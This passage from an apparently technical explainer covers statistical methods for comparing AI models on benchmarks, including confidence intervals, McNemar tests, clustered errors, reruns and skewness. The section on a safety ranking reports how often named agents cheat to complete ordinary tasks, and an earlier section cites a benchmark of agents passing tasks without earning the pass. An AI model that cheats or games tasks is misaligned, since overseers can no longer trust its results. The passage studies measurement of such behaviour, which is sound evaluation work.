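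The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the normal curve. Its lower limit is the accuracy at which a model would have a 2.5 per cent chance of scoring at least as high as it did, and its upper limit is the accuracy at which it would have a 2.5 per cent chance of scoring at least as low. Coverage is never below 95 per cent but is often well above it, so the interval is wider than necessary. Brown, Cai and DasGupta call it "wastefully conservative" in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (2001).

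The Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution describing what the analyst believes about the accuracy before seeing the results. With a uniform prior, $k$ correct answers out of $n$ give an updated distribution of Beta$(1+k,\,1+n-k)$, and the interval is the middle 95 per cent of it. This is called a credible interval. The 95 per cent is the probability that the accuracy lies inside the interval, given the data and the prior, rather than the share of repeated samples in which the interval would contain the accuracy.

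| Method | 20 right out of 20 | 19 right out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 100 to 100% | 85.4 to 104.6% |
| Wilson | 83.9 to 100% | 76.4 to 99.1% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 83.2 to 100% | 75.1 to 99.9% |
| Beta posterior, uniform prior | 83.9 to 99.9% | 76.2 to 98.8% |

The three alternatives differ by about a point, while the normal interval is wrong by many points at the lower end.

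For the difference between two models, Robert Newcombe's 1998 interval combines two Wilson intervals. If these run from $l_A$ to $u_A$ and from $l_B$ to $u_B$, the lower limit for the difference is

$$(\bar s_A-\bar s_B)-\sqrt{(\bar s_A-l_A)^2+(u_B-\bar s_B)^2},$$

and the upper limit uses the other two distances in the same way. For models that answered the same questions, another term under the square root allows for the correlation between their scores. Bowyer and colleagues consider the method better than the normal interval but harder to implement, as standard software libraries lack it.

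The Bonett–Price interval is a simpler choice for paired scores. It adds one imaginary win for each model, then applies the normal formula as if there were two more questions. If two models agree on all 100 questions, the ordinary paired interval runs from 0 to 0, while the Bonett–Price interval runs from −2.7 to 2.7 points. In Arawjo's synthetic comparisons, which included very lopsided ones, coverage never fell below 91.0 per cent for the Newcombe interval or 91.7 per cent for the Bonett–Price interval.

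### Did the simulations favour the Bayesian method?

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals for most purposes, partly because of their excellent coverage in the simulations. But the simulated accuracies came from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian method takes as its prior, and this guarantees a good result. Write $\pi$ for the distribution of accuracies, $k$ for the number of correct answers and $I_k$ for the interval an analyst would calculate from it. The average coverage can be rearranged as

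$$\int P(\theta\in I_k\mid\theta)\,\pi(\theta)\,d\theta=\sum_k P(k)\,P(\theta\in I_k\mid k).$$

If the analyst's prior is $\pi$, the last probability is 95 per cent for every $k$, by the definition of the Bayesian interval. The interval's average coverage must therefore be 95 per cent, whether N is 3 or 100. The same argument applies to the paired experiment, where the correlations also came from the method's own prior. The Bayesian method's good coverage in these experiments is thus a mathematical identity, up to simulation error, and not evidence about real models. The case against the normal interval doesn't depend on this coverage, since the Wilson interval uses no prior and also did well.

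Bowyer and colleagues tested a mismatched prior by keeping it uniform while drawing the accuracies from distributions concentrated around 50, 83 or 17 per cent. The Bayesian intervals were too wide at small N, but this problem shrank quickly as N grew. Results were similar when they fixed the accuracy at 50, 80 or 95 per cent and simulated 3,000 datasets for each. The Bayesian intervals' coverage was generally no worse than the normal interval's, and often better. These checks support the recommendation, but only with the weaker claim that when a mismatched prior distorts the intervals, it usually makes them too wide rather than too narrow.

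In a check especially relevant to false positives, Bowyer and colleagues fixed model A's accuracy at 50, 80 or 95 per cent and set model B's equal to it, or 3 or 8 points lower. When the models were equally good, the paired normal interval and the Bayesian interval had very similar coverage. The Bayesian advantage appeared only as the gap grew. Intervals of zero width help to explain this. When two models agree on every item, the paired interval runs from 0 to 0, which is correct only if there is no true difference. Suppose A beats B on 2 per cent of items and never loses. On 100 questions there is a 13 per cent chance that the models never disagree, so the interval covers the true gap only about 87 per cent of the time. The paired interval can therefore cover a real gap poorly and still have a reasonable false positive rate.

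Arawjo reports that the Bayesian method for paired scores deteriorates beyond about 125 items. In the same work, the false positive rate of a Bayesian test for right-or-wrong scores rose from 2.1 per cent with 20 items to 9.4 per cent with 100. The method's computation is a likely cause. Bowyer and colleagues draw 10,000 sets of parameters from the prior and weight them by how well they fit the data. As the benchmark grows, fewer of the draws fit well, so the limits of the interval depend on a small number of them. More draws or a better sampling algorithm should help, so this needn't count against Bayesian intervals in general. Arawjo's finding does contradict the claim by Bowyer and colleagues that their recommended methods perform no worse with many questions. They simulated benchmarks of up to 100 questions, although the advice in their title extends to a few hundred.

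### Why there is no safe number

Bowyer and colleagues decline to say how many questions make the normal approximation safe. They say the number would depend heavily on context and be hard to work out in advance, and that they worded their title to avoid suggesting that such a threshold exists. Their recommended alternatives are just as easy to use, so they see little benefit in trying to find out whether a benchmark has enough questions.

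Exact calculations by Brown and colleagues support the refusal. With 100 questions, the nominal 95 per cent interval contains the true accuracy 95.2 per cent of the time if that accuracy is 10.6 per cent, but only 91.1 per cent of the time if it is 10.7 per cent. Adding questions can also reduce this coverage. At an accuracy of 50 per cent, coverage falls from 95.1 per cent with 17 questions to 91.9 per cent with 40. At an accuracy of 20 per cent, it falls from 94.6 per cent with 30 questions to 92.8 per cent with 98.

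The most extreme drops in coverage occur with rare events. If a model succeeds (or fails) 0.5 per cent of the time, coverage climbs slowly to 94.5 per cent at 591 questions and then drops to 79.2 per cent at 592. This happens because the interval calculated from exactly one success has an upper limit of about 2.958/n. That limit is 0.5006 per cent with 591 questions, just above the true rate, and 0.4997 per cent with 592, just below it. About 15 per cent of samples contain exactly one success, and all of their intervals now miss the true rate. Coverage recovers to 94.8 per cent at 953 questions and falls to 85.2 per cent at 954, when the interval from two successes starts to miss as well.

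Textbooks often require, for example, at least five expected successes and five expected failures. Brown and colleagues show that under this rule the worst-case coverage is no better than 87.5 per cent, however many questions the benchmark has. Requiring ten of each raises that limit only to 92.6 per cent.

Miller uses the normal approximation by default but doesn't say how many questions it needs either. He recommends that new evaluations contain at least 1,000 questions so that they can detect small differences, not to make the normal curve accurate. At that size, most of his disagreement with Bowyer and colleagues disappears. The 954-question example shows that neither side's number is enough when one outcome is rare. Fewer than five successes are expected in that example, and the accuracy of the normal approximation depends much more on the expected number of successes than on the total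 number of questions.

### McNemar's test

When two models are compared on the same right-or-wrong questions, the corresponding count is the number of discordant items, which one model gets right and the other gets wrong. McNemar's test, published by Quinn McNemar in 1947, uses only these items. Its ordinary (asymptotic) form compares Wang's shortcut for the paired z-score, $(W_A-W_B)/\sqrt{W_A+W_B}$, with the normal curve.

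The exact form uses coin-toss probabilities instead, as in the earlier check on the 18-to-8 split. With $m=W_A+W_B$ discordant items, the chance of exactly $k$ wins for A is $\binom{m}{k}/2^m$. The exact p-value is twice the probability of a result at least as bad for the losing model:

$$p_{\text{exact}}=2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(W_A,W_B)}\binom{m}{k}\frac{1}{2^m}.$$

The mid-p form counts only half the probability of the observed split in each tail, so it subtracts $\binom{m}{W_A}/2^m$ from the exact p-value. (If the split is even, the exact p-value is 1 and the mid-p value is 1 minus half the probability of that split.)

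Suppose that on a 100-item benchmark model A gets all 100 right and model B gets 95. B's five errors are the only discordant items, meaning items that just one model got right. The average difference is 0.05 and the paired standard error is 0.0219, so the z-score is 2.28 and the normal p-value is 0.022. The asymptotic McNemar test gives 0.025. The exact test gives 0.0625, because if each discordant item were equally likely to favor either model, all five would favor the same one 1 time in 16. The mid-p value is 0.031. The exact test needs at least six discordant items to reach significance at the 0.05 level.

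Now suppose the models disagree on 20 items, which split 15 to 5. The McNemar ratio is $10/\sqrt{20}$ = 2.24, the same as $5/\sqrt5$, so the normal p-value is again 0.025. The exact p-value is 0.041 and the mid-p value is 0.027. The next table adds three splits, including the 18-to-8 split behind the 70-to-60 comparison.

| Split of discordant items | Normal p | Exact p | Mid-p |
|---|---|---|---|
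| 5 to 0 | 0.025 | 0.0625 | 0.031 |
| 8 to 1 | 0.020 | 0.039 | 0.021 |
| 15 to 5 | 0.025 | 0.041 | 0.027 |
| 18 to 8 | 0.050 | 0.076 | 0.052 |
| 275 to 225 | 0.025 | 0.028 | 0.025 |

The 8-to-1 split comes from *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), which uses it to explain the test. On 20 instances, one method corrects eight of another method's errors but gets one instance wrong that the other got right. All three p-values are below 0.05, so 20 questions can be enough when the difference between the methods is large.

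Confidence intervals for the 100-to-95 comparison disagree much as the p-values do. The ordinary paired interval runs from 0.7 to 9.3 points, and Newcombe's runs from 0.3 to 11.2 (with the correlation set to zero, since A's scores don't vary). Both exclude zero, but the Bonett–Price interval, which runs from −0.1 to 9.9, includes it. A's advantage is borderline, and whether it counts as significant depends on the method.

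### Exact, mid-p or normal?

The exact test seems safe, and many researchers use it when there are few discordant items. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) follows a common convention by using the exact test below 25 discordant items and a continuity-corrected normal test at 25 or more. The correction subtracts 1 from the absolute difference $|W_A-W_B|$ to allow for whole-number counts.

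Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) advise against both of those tests in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*. They calculated false positive rates at a nominal level of 5 per cent by going through every possible outcome rather than by simulation. Their 9,595 scenarios combined 19 sample sizes from 10 to 100 pairs with 101 success rates and five strengths of association between the paired results.

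| Test | Average false positive rate | Highest rate | Scenarios above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymptotic | 4.30% | 5.37% | 29% |
| Continuity-corrected | 1.90% | 3.57% | none |
| Exact | 2.01% | 3.67% | none |
| Mid-p | 3.49% | 4.95% | none |

The asymptotic test's false positive rate depends heavily on the number of discordant items. It is 7.6 per cent with exactly 26 discordant items, but only 4.3 per cent with 25 and 3.6 per cent with 28. A redrawn benchmark would usually produce a different number, so Fagerland and colleagues average over it. The high and low rates largely cancel, which is why the highest rate they find is only 5.37 per cent. Even on a 100-item benchmark with a discordance rate of 5 per cent, the test's overall false positive rate is about 4.7 per cent.

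The normal approximation is therefore much better at controlling false positives in a paired 5 per cent test than the coverage results suggest. Its false positive rate stays close to or below 5 per cent even for samples of 10 to 30 pairs, where Fagerland and colleagues found a maximum of 5.29 per cent. Individual p-values can still be inaccurate. If two models disagree on five questions and one of them wins all five, the approximation gives a p-value of 2.5 per cent, but equally good models with five disagreements would produce such a sweep 6.25 per cent of the time.

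The exact test's false positive rate never exceeds the nominal level, however many discordant items there are, but the test needs more data to detect real differences. To detect a 15-point difference 80 per cent of the time, it needed about 113 pairs on average, compared with 104 for the mid-p test and 103 for the asymptotic test. Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p test, or the asymptotic test for anyone who accepts small but frequent violations of the nominal level. Arawjo also recommends the mid-p test. In his simulations with real benchmark data, it had an average false positive rate of 3.2 per cent and detected 33.5 per cent of real differences, compared with 1.7 and 29.0 per cent for the exact test. The mid-p test's false positive rate reached 8.7 per cent in the worst case, but some of that is probably simulation noise, because each case had only 300 repetitions.

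The mid-p test is a sensible default for routine comparisons. The exact test is preferable when a false positive would have serious consequences and there are only a few discordant items, because the mid-p test rejects with just five discordant items if they all favor the same model.

### When failures are rare

Safety tests often look for rare behaviour, so counts of 0 or 1 can decide the result. In *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of formatting errors, Qwen3-7B made no errors of one type on about 180 prompts. The normal interval for its failure rate would run from 0 to 0, but the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 2.1 per cent, so the result is compatible with a failure on one prompt in 50. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), which measures how often agents pass tasks without earning the pass, uses Wilson intervals for the same reason.

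The alternatives also have weaknesses at very low rates. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) is too optimistic in stating that the Wilson interval has close to nominal coverage with as few as three attempts, even for success rates near 0 or 1. With one success in three attempts, the interval's lower limit is 6.15 per cent. If the true rate is just below that, the interval misses it whenever there is at least one success, so coverage is only about 83 per cent. Brown and colleagues show that similar dips persist in large samples. When the expected number of failures is about 0.18, a single failure puts the whole interval above the true failure rate, and coverage is 83.8 per cent.

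The Bayesian interval can miss a very low failure rate. After no failures on 180 prompts, the middle 95 per cent of the posterior starts at 0.014 per cent. A model that fails once in 100,000 prompts would almost always produce that result, so the interval would almost always exclude its true failure rate of 0.001 per cent. Brown and colleagues avoid this in their own Bayesian interval by setting the lower limit to zero when there are no failures.

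Comparisons between models are harder still, because prompts on which neither model fails add nothing to McNemar's test. If model A never fails and model B fails five times, the exact p-value is 0.0625 whether there were 100 prompts or 10,000. A single discordant item always gives an exact p-value of 1. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected two of 20 flawed items in a first run and one of the same 20 in a second. The number of rejections halved, but only one verdict had changed, so p = 1. Opus 5 went from nine rejections out of 18 to eight on another set, also with p = 1. But seven of its verdicts had changed, four in one direction and three in the other, so this test could have produced a significant result.

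When failures are rare, a sample must be large enough to produce discordant items. Suppose B fails on 0.5 per cent of prompts and A never does. The exact test needs at least six failures by B to reach significance, and getting them with 80 per cent probability takes about 1,600 prompts. The mid-p test needs five, which takes about 1,300. If A fails on 0.25 per cent of prompts, and the models never fail on the same prompt, Miller's sample-size formula gives about 9,400.

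## What if the items are not independent?

These sample sizes hold only if every prompt is an independent draw from the population. Suppose an evaluator writes 50 scenarios and rewords each one 20 times. A model that fails on one wording will often fail on the others, so the 1,000 prompts carry less information than 1,000 unrelated ones would. The central limit theorem still applies, but to the average scores of the 50 scenarios. The distribution of the overall average gets closer to normal as the number of independent scenarios grows, and rewording does not increase that number.

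### Related questions

Statisticians call such groups clusters, and many benchmarks contain them. Reading-comprehension tests such as DROP and RACE ask several questions about each passage, and MGSM repeats each of its school mathematics questions in many languages. Miller treats the clusters as independent draws but allows items in the same cluster to be correlated. The standard error of a paired difference is then

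$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\frac1n\sqrt{\sum_c\sum_i\sum_j(d_{i,c}-\bar d)(d_{j,c}-\bar d)}=\frac1n\sqrt{\sum_c T_c^2},\qquad T_c=\sum_i(d_{i,c}-\bar d),$$

where $d_{i,c}$ is the paired difference on item $i$ of cluster $c$. The second form follows because the products within a cluster add up to the square of that cluster's total, $T_c$. If items in a cluster vary independently, their deviations mostly cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If they move together, the totals grow and so does the standard error.

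Take the 70-to-60 comparison again, and suppose its 100 questions are about 20 passages, with five questions on each. Model A's 18 wins and model B's 8 might fall like this:

| A's wins minus B's wins on a passage | +4 | +3 | +2 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of passages | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 1 |

A is ahead by 0.5 questions per passage on average, and the squared deviations from 0.5 sum to 49. The clustered standard error is therefore 7/100 = 0.07, compared with 0.05 when we ignore how the questions are grouped into passages. With the same answers, the z-score falls from 1.99 to 1.43 and the p-value rises from 0.047 to 0.15.

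A simpler formula shows what drives the loss. If every cluster has $m$ items, and any two items in the same cluster have correlation $\rho$, the variance of a cluster's total is $m\sigma^2+m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2$. That is $1+(m-1)\rho$ times the variance for independent items, so the effective sample size, the number of independent items that would carry the same information, is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

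In the example the variance grew by a factor of 49/25 = 1.96, which corresponds to a correlation of $\rho = 0.24$ and an effective sample size of 51. Even a correlation of 0.1 would have raised the p-value to 0.09. Asking more questions about the same 20 passages could not raise the effective sample size above the number of clusters divided by $\rho$, here about 83.

Miller measured both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The last two columns below follow from the measured ratios, assuming the clusters within each benchmark are equal in size.

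| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Naive SE (points) | Clustered SE (points) | Ratio | Effective sample size | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 1,030 | 0.54 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 710 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 2,890 | 0.09 |

A test whose standard error is too small by these factors would have a Type I error rate of about 52 per cent on DROP, 30 per cent on MGSM and 7.5 per cent on RACE-H, instead of 5 per cent. Those rates are probably too high for paired comparisons, because the factors describe the scores of single models, and part of the correlation in those scores comes from passages that are hard for every model. Pairing removes that part, but not any correlation from passages that suit one model better than the other.

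The effective sample size determines how wide the error bars should be, but whether the average is close to normally distributed depends on the cluster totals, because the central limit theorem applies to their sum. DROP has 588 clusters, so unless a few passages dominate, an analyst who uses the clustered standard error can still treat the average as normally distributed.

### Too few clusters

On small benchmarks the clustered formula can fail too. Bowyer and colleagues tested it by simulation, with the same protocol as their other experiments. They drew a model's overall accuracy $\theta$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and gave each cluster its own accuracy from a beta distribution centred on $\theta$:

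$$\theta_t\sim\mathrm{Beta}(\kappa\theta,\ \kappa(1-\theta)),\qquad \kappa\sim\mathrm{Gamma}(1,1).$$

When $\kappa$ is small, accuracy varies widely across clusters, so a model does very well on some passages and very badly on others. With little data, the ordinary and clustered normal intervals both missed their nominal coverage, as did the methods that ignore clusters, including the Wilson interval. Only a Bayesian interval built on the clustered model had the right coverage at every sample size.

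The Bayesian method's success is mathematically guaranteed here too, because the data came from its own prior. The simulated questions are also more strongly correlated within clusters than those in most benchmarks. Two questions in the same cluster have correlation $1/(\kappa+1)$, which averages about 0.60 over the draws of $\kappa$. This is slightly above the correlation implied for DROP and more than six times that for RACE-H. The experiment shows that the clustered formula can fail, but probably exaggerates how badly the formula fails on an ordinary benchmark of the same size.

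Part of the trouble is the variance estimate. The formula measures deviations from the observed average, which the clusters at hand have themselves determined. With a single cluster the deviations add up to exactly zero, so the standard error is zero however much the scores vary. With $G$ clusters of equal size, the estimated variance is on average $(G-1)/G$ of the true one, or 10 per cent too low for ten clusters. It also varies a great deal from sample to sample, and whenever it comes out low the z-score is too high. Even if the cluster totals were exactly normal, a test that rejects beyond 1.96 would have these Type I error rates:

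| Clusters | Type I error rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 15% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 20 | 7.1% |
| 50 | 5.8% |

Multiplying the variance by $G/(G-1)$ and taking the cut-off from Student's t-distribution with $G-1$ degrees of freedom fixes this part. With ten clusters, the cut-off is 2.26.

That repair relies on the cluster totals being normal, which is doubtful for right-or-wrong questions when answers within a passage are highly correlated. A model then tends to get a whole passage right or wrong, so ten passages behave like ten questions, and ten totals are too few to check whether they are normally distributed. Skewness causes the largest errors with so few clusters. Clusters of unequal size make the normal approximation worse, because a passage with a third of the questions can dominate the average, which Lindeberg's condition rules out.

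### Reruns are clusters too

Ten attempts at the same question form a cluster because they share its difficulty. The correlation between two attempts is the variance from the choice of questions divided by the total variance. In Miller's example of evenly spread difficulty, it is (1/12)/(1/4) = 1/3. Ten attempts at each of 100 questions therefore have an effective sample size of 1,000/(1 + 9/3) = 250, and more attempts per question cannot raise it above 300. If accuracy is 50 per cent, pooling all 1,000 answers gives a standard error of 1.6 points instead of the correct 3.2. A z-score calculated with half the correct standard error exceeds 1.96 in either direction by chance about a third of the time. Averaging the attempts at each question and then calculating the standard error from the 100 averages corrects this.

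Before any averaging, the total paired variance is easy to predict. With one attempt per question, and for models of similar strength, Wang found that

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B)\approx \mathbb{E}[A]\,(1-\mathbb{E}[A]),$$

where $\mathbb{E}[A]$ is model A's accuracy. The error bar on the gap between two models is thus about as wide as the error bar on one model's score, whereas two independent models would have twice the variance.

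Wang explains the rule with a simple statistical model. Each question has a success probability $u$, the same for both models, and across questions $u$ follows a Beta$(p,1-p)$ distribution, where $p$ is the models' accuracy. Both models therefore get most questions either nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Given $u$, the two models' answers are independent, so the variance of their difference is $2u(1-u)$. The average of $u(1-u)$ across questions is $p(1-p)/2$, so the average variance is $p(1-p)$.

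When two models are equally accurate, the variance of the difference in their right-or-wrong scores equals the share of questions that only one of them answers correctly, so the rule can also be used to predict how often they will disagree. At 50 per cent accuracy they should disagree on about 25 per cent of questions, and at 90 per cent on about 9 per cent. An evaluator can therefore estimate, before running a 100-question benchmark, that two models expected to score 90 per cent should disagree on only about nine questions.

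The rule has exceptions. Near the guessing rate on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, the noise is closer to what two independent models would produce. Two results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, did not follow the trend because a system used a fixed filter instead of drawing a new answer. All the measurements use right-or-wrong scoring, and Wang does not correct for clusters, so the rule would understate the noise on a benchmark like DROP.

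The luck of the answers, as noted earlier, usually outweighs the choice of questions. On MATH500, a mathematics benchmark, the paired standard error from the questions is typically less than half of the one from the answers. For HumanEval at around 50 per cent accuracy, Wang's full figures are:

| Comparison | Standard error of the gap | Gap needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6% | 11% |
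| Unpaired, averaged over reruns | 4% | 8% |
| Paired | 4% | 8% |
| Paired, averaged over reruns | 1–2% | 2–4% |

Averaging can help even more when comparing two versions of one model. Wang analysed a training experiment on SWE-bench Verified in which both versions started from the same checkpoint, and the noise from the questions was about a sixth of the noise from the answers. Averaging each version's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the z-score from 1.7 to 3.5 on the same 500 questions.

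Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words, to reduce randomness in the scores without more reruns. In his true-or-false example, the questions' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, the model always gets a question right if its probability was above one half and always gets it wrong otherwise. The prediction variance, which comes from randomness in the answers, disappears, but the data variance, which comes from differences between questions, triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The total is unchanged, and more reruns can no longer reduce it. Wang's measurements on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, are consistent with this. Randomness in the answers contributed more noise at a temperature of 0.8, and differences between questions contributed more at 0.2, while the total stayed about the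 same.

Rerunning the models on the same questions does not add independent items. With more reruns, the average paired difference on each question converges to the gap between the two models' success probabilities on it. If the models are equally reliable on 95 of 100 questions and differ greatly on the other five, the average score difference depends on those five. Its standard error may be small, but how well a normal distribution fits depends on how many such questions a new sample of benchmark questions would contain.

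Question noise is also harder to measure when there are few reruns, because leftover answer noise looks like a difference between questions. With five attempts per question on MATH500, Wang found that the uncorrected estimate of the paired data variance was off by about 70 per cent, even with 2,000 resampled questions. Subtracting the expected leftover noise removes most of this error.

### Three to five training runs

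To compare training methods, a developer trains a model several times with each method and compares the average scores. Only the random seed, which determines things like the starting weights, changes between runs of the same method. The independent unit is then the training run rather than the question. A seed can raise or lower a model's performance on many questions at once, so a benchmark with thousands of questions can't make up for having only three runs.

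Wang tested pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. If the seed added no noise beyond item noise, about 5 per cent of the pairs should have differed significantly at the 5 per cent level. More pairs than that differed on NQ, a question-answering benchmark, and fewer did on HellaSwag. A researcher who accounted only for item noise on NQ would credit some training methods with gains that came from the choice of seed.

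The spread in scores between training seeds is hard to estimate. In an example from Wang, a model answers 100 questions five times. We can estimate the answer noise from the variance of the five overall scores, or by measuring the variance on each question and averaging over the 100 questions. The second estimate is about 500 times less variable, but it requires the noise to be independent across questions. That holds for reruns of a fixed model but not for training seeds, so a developer with five training runs can use only the five overall scores.

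With three runs per method, the t-distribution has four degrees of freedom and its 5 per cent cut-off is 2.78. Using 1.96 instead gives a Type I error rate of 12 per cent, or 8.6 per cent with five runs per method. These figures assume normally distributed run scores, and a single run in which training collapses would break that assumption. Without assuming normality, three runs per method can't reach significance at the 5 per cent level. If the methods are equally good, all 20 ways of dividing six scores into two groups of three are equally likely, so even when every run of the new method beats every run of the old one, the two-sided p-value is 2/20 = 0.10. With five runs per method, there are 252 ways to divide the scores, and the same result gives a p-value of 0.008.

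### Averages over a few benchmarks

A composite score averages the results of several benchmarks. If the claim concerns those particular benchmarks, the composite's standard error comes from the items in each, and the smallest benchmark can account for nearly all of it. Wang warns that a plain average of MMLU and HumanEval, which have in round numbers 10,000 and 100 questions, is likely to be worse than MMLU alone. At 50 per cent accuracy, the rule for paired variance gives standard errors of 0.5 points for MMLU and 5 points for HumanEval. The standard error of the average is then $\tfrac12\sqrt{0.5^2+5^2}$ = 2.5 points, five times that of MMLU, and 99 per cent of the variance comes from HumanEval. The composite's distribution is therefore only about as normal as that of an average over 100 questions, even though it includes 10,100.

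Wang suggests combining z-scores instead:

$$\bar z=\frac{\sum_k w_k z_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k w_k^2}}.$$

Setting every weight $w_k$ to 1 counts the benchmarks equally, while $w_k=\sqrt{n_k}$ counts the questions equally. In Miller's invented comparison, one model leads by 2.5 points on MATH but trails by 3.1 on HumanEval and 2.7 on MGSM. The paired standard errors are 0.7, 2.1 and 1.7, so the z-scores are 3.6, −1.5 and −1.6. The combined z-score is only 0.3 with equal weights but 1.8 with $w_k=\sqrt{n_k}$.

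A broader claim, such as that one model is better at coding and mathematics in general, requires treating the benchmarks as a sample of all the tests someone might have used, which leaves only three independent units. The average gap is −1.1 points with a standard error of 1.8, the t cut-off for three units is 4.30, and the 95 per cent interval runs from −8.9 to 6.7 points. MATH's 5,000 questions measure one of the three gaps very precisely, but that barely narrows the interval.

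### Cheating rates from 25 scenarios

A safety ranking from December 2026 combines few tasks, repeated runs and possible clusters. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the AI security startup Gray Swan, includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios belong to 11 environments and that each variant ran five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8 per cent, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 tied at 4.1 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0 per cent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash came last at 62.8 per cent.

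A paired test needs each model's rate on each scenario. Gray Swan publishes its charts and the data behind them but keeps the benchmark items private, and Faisal describes the public data as broken down by model and by environment. From that data, an outsider could pair two models over the 11 environments but not over the 25 scenarios.

The missing detail matters most for models that rarely cheat. A score of about 4 per cent means that the 25 scenario rates add up to about 1. The standard error across scenarios is 4.0 points if the model cheats every time in one scenario and never in the others, but 1.6 points if it cheats in a fifth of its runs in each of five scenarios and never in the rest. Faisal quotes an interval of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Opus 5.5, which is about as wide as the second pattern would produce. The interval extends further above the estimate of 4.1 than below it, so it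 isn't the usual estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8 per cent could come from a single cheating run out of five in one scenario. Suppose it does, and Fable 5.2 never cheats in that scenario. The z-score for the gap between them is then about 1.7 if Fable 5.2's cheating is spread over five scenarios and 0.8 if it is all in one. Neither is significant, so the published averages alone don't establish that GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat less than Fable 5.2 on new scenarios. More runs of the same 25 scenarios would give more precise rates for those scenarios, but wouldn't establish that either.

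The 62-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash is statistically significant even if the scenarios are not independent. With 25 independent scenarios, the standard error can't exceed about 10 points no matter how the cheating is distributed, so the z-score is at least 6. If scenarios in the same environment always gave the same result, and the environments were equal in size, there would be only 11 independent units. The standard error could then reach 16 points and the z-score could fall to 3.9, still far above the t cut-off of 2.23.

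## What does skewness do to the false positive rate?

Even when a clustered standard error makes the error bars the right width, a test can make most of its mistakes in one direction if the paired differences are skewed. On 50 items with a skewness of 1, a 5 per cent test reports a false difference about 5 per cent of the time, but it wrongly favours one model almost three times as often as the other.

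### How far each tail moves

The normal approximation keeps only the first term of Laplace's expansion. The Edgeworth expansion, which takes its name from the economist and statistician Francis Edgeworth, turns the later terms into corrections to the tail probabilities. Let $\gamma$ be the skewness of a single paired difference and $\varphi(x)$ the height of the standard normal curve at $x$. For an analyst who knew the true standard error, the first correction would be

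$$P(Z_n\le x)\approx\Phi(x)-\frac{\gamma}{6\sqrt n}(x^2-1)\,\varphi(x).$$

In practice the standard error comes from the same items as the average, and this changes the answer. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, gives the moments of the t-statistic when there is no true difference. Its mean is $-\gamma/(2\sqrt n)$ instead of 0, and its third central moment is $-2\gamma/\sqrt n$. For any statistic $T$ with variance near 1, a small mean $m$ and a small third central moment $k$, the first-order expansion is

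$$P(T\le x)\approx\Phi(x)-\varphi(x)\left[m+\frac{k}{6}(x^2-1)\right].$$

Substituting the two moments gives

$$P(T\le x)\approx\Phi(x)+\varphi(x)\,\frac{(2x^2+1)\,\gamma}{6\sqrt n}.$$

*A Sheet of Maple to Compute Second-Order Edgeworth Expansions and Related Quantities* (2018) derives such expansions by computer algebra and arrives at the same polynomial.

Because $x$ appears only as a square, the correction is the same at $-z$ and at $z$. At $-z$ it adds to the left tail. At $z$ it adds to the probability of falling below the cut-off, so it subtracts from the right tail:

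$$\text{left tail}\approx\frac{\alpha}{2}+\frac{\varphi(z)(2z^2+1)\gamma}{6\sqrt n},\qquad \text{right tail}\approx\frac{\alpha}{2}-\frac{\varphi(z)(2z^2+1)\gamma}{6\sqrt n}.$$

For a 5 per cent test, $z=1.96$, $\varphi(z)=0.0584$ and $2z^2+1=8.68$, so $\varphi(z)(2z^2+1)=0.507$. With a skewness of 1 and 50 items, the shift is $0.507/(6\sqrt{50})=0.012$. This raises the left tail from 2.5 to 3.7 per cent and lowers the right tail from 2.5 to 1.3 per cent.

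The two shifts cancel in the total, which changes only through the next term of the expansion. Owen (2025), in *Coverage errors for Student's t confidence intervals comparable to those in Hall*, gives that term for the 95 per cent t interval. With $\eta$ for the excess kurtosis, the error in coverage is

$$\frac{2}{n}\left(0.14\,\eta-2.12\,\gamma^2\right)\varphi(1.96).$$

If the differences follow a gamma distribution with a skewness of 1, their excess kurtosis is 1.5. Coverage on 50 items is then 0.45 percentage points too low, which makes the total false positive rate about 5.4 per cent. Half of the extra 0.45 points goes to each tail, so better estimates of the tail rates are 3.9 and 1.5 per cent. With 100 times as many items, the shift in each tail would fall to a tenth of its size and the error in the total to a hundredth.

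Hesterberg argues that almost all statistical findings are one-sided in the end. For example, nobody reports that a new teaching method was significantly different from the old one without saying which was better. Model comparisons are also meant to show which model is ahead, so unequal tails matter even when the test is two-sided. An evaluator could accept them if the only question were whether two models differ. Hesterberg accepts two-sided tests but objects when their errors fall mostly on one side.

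### Why the left tail grows

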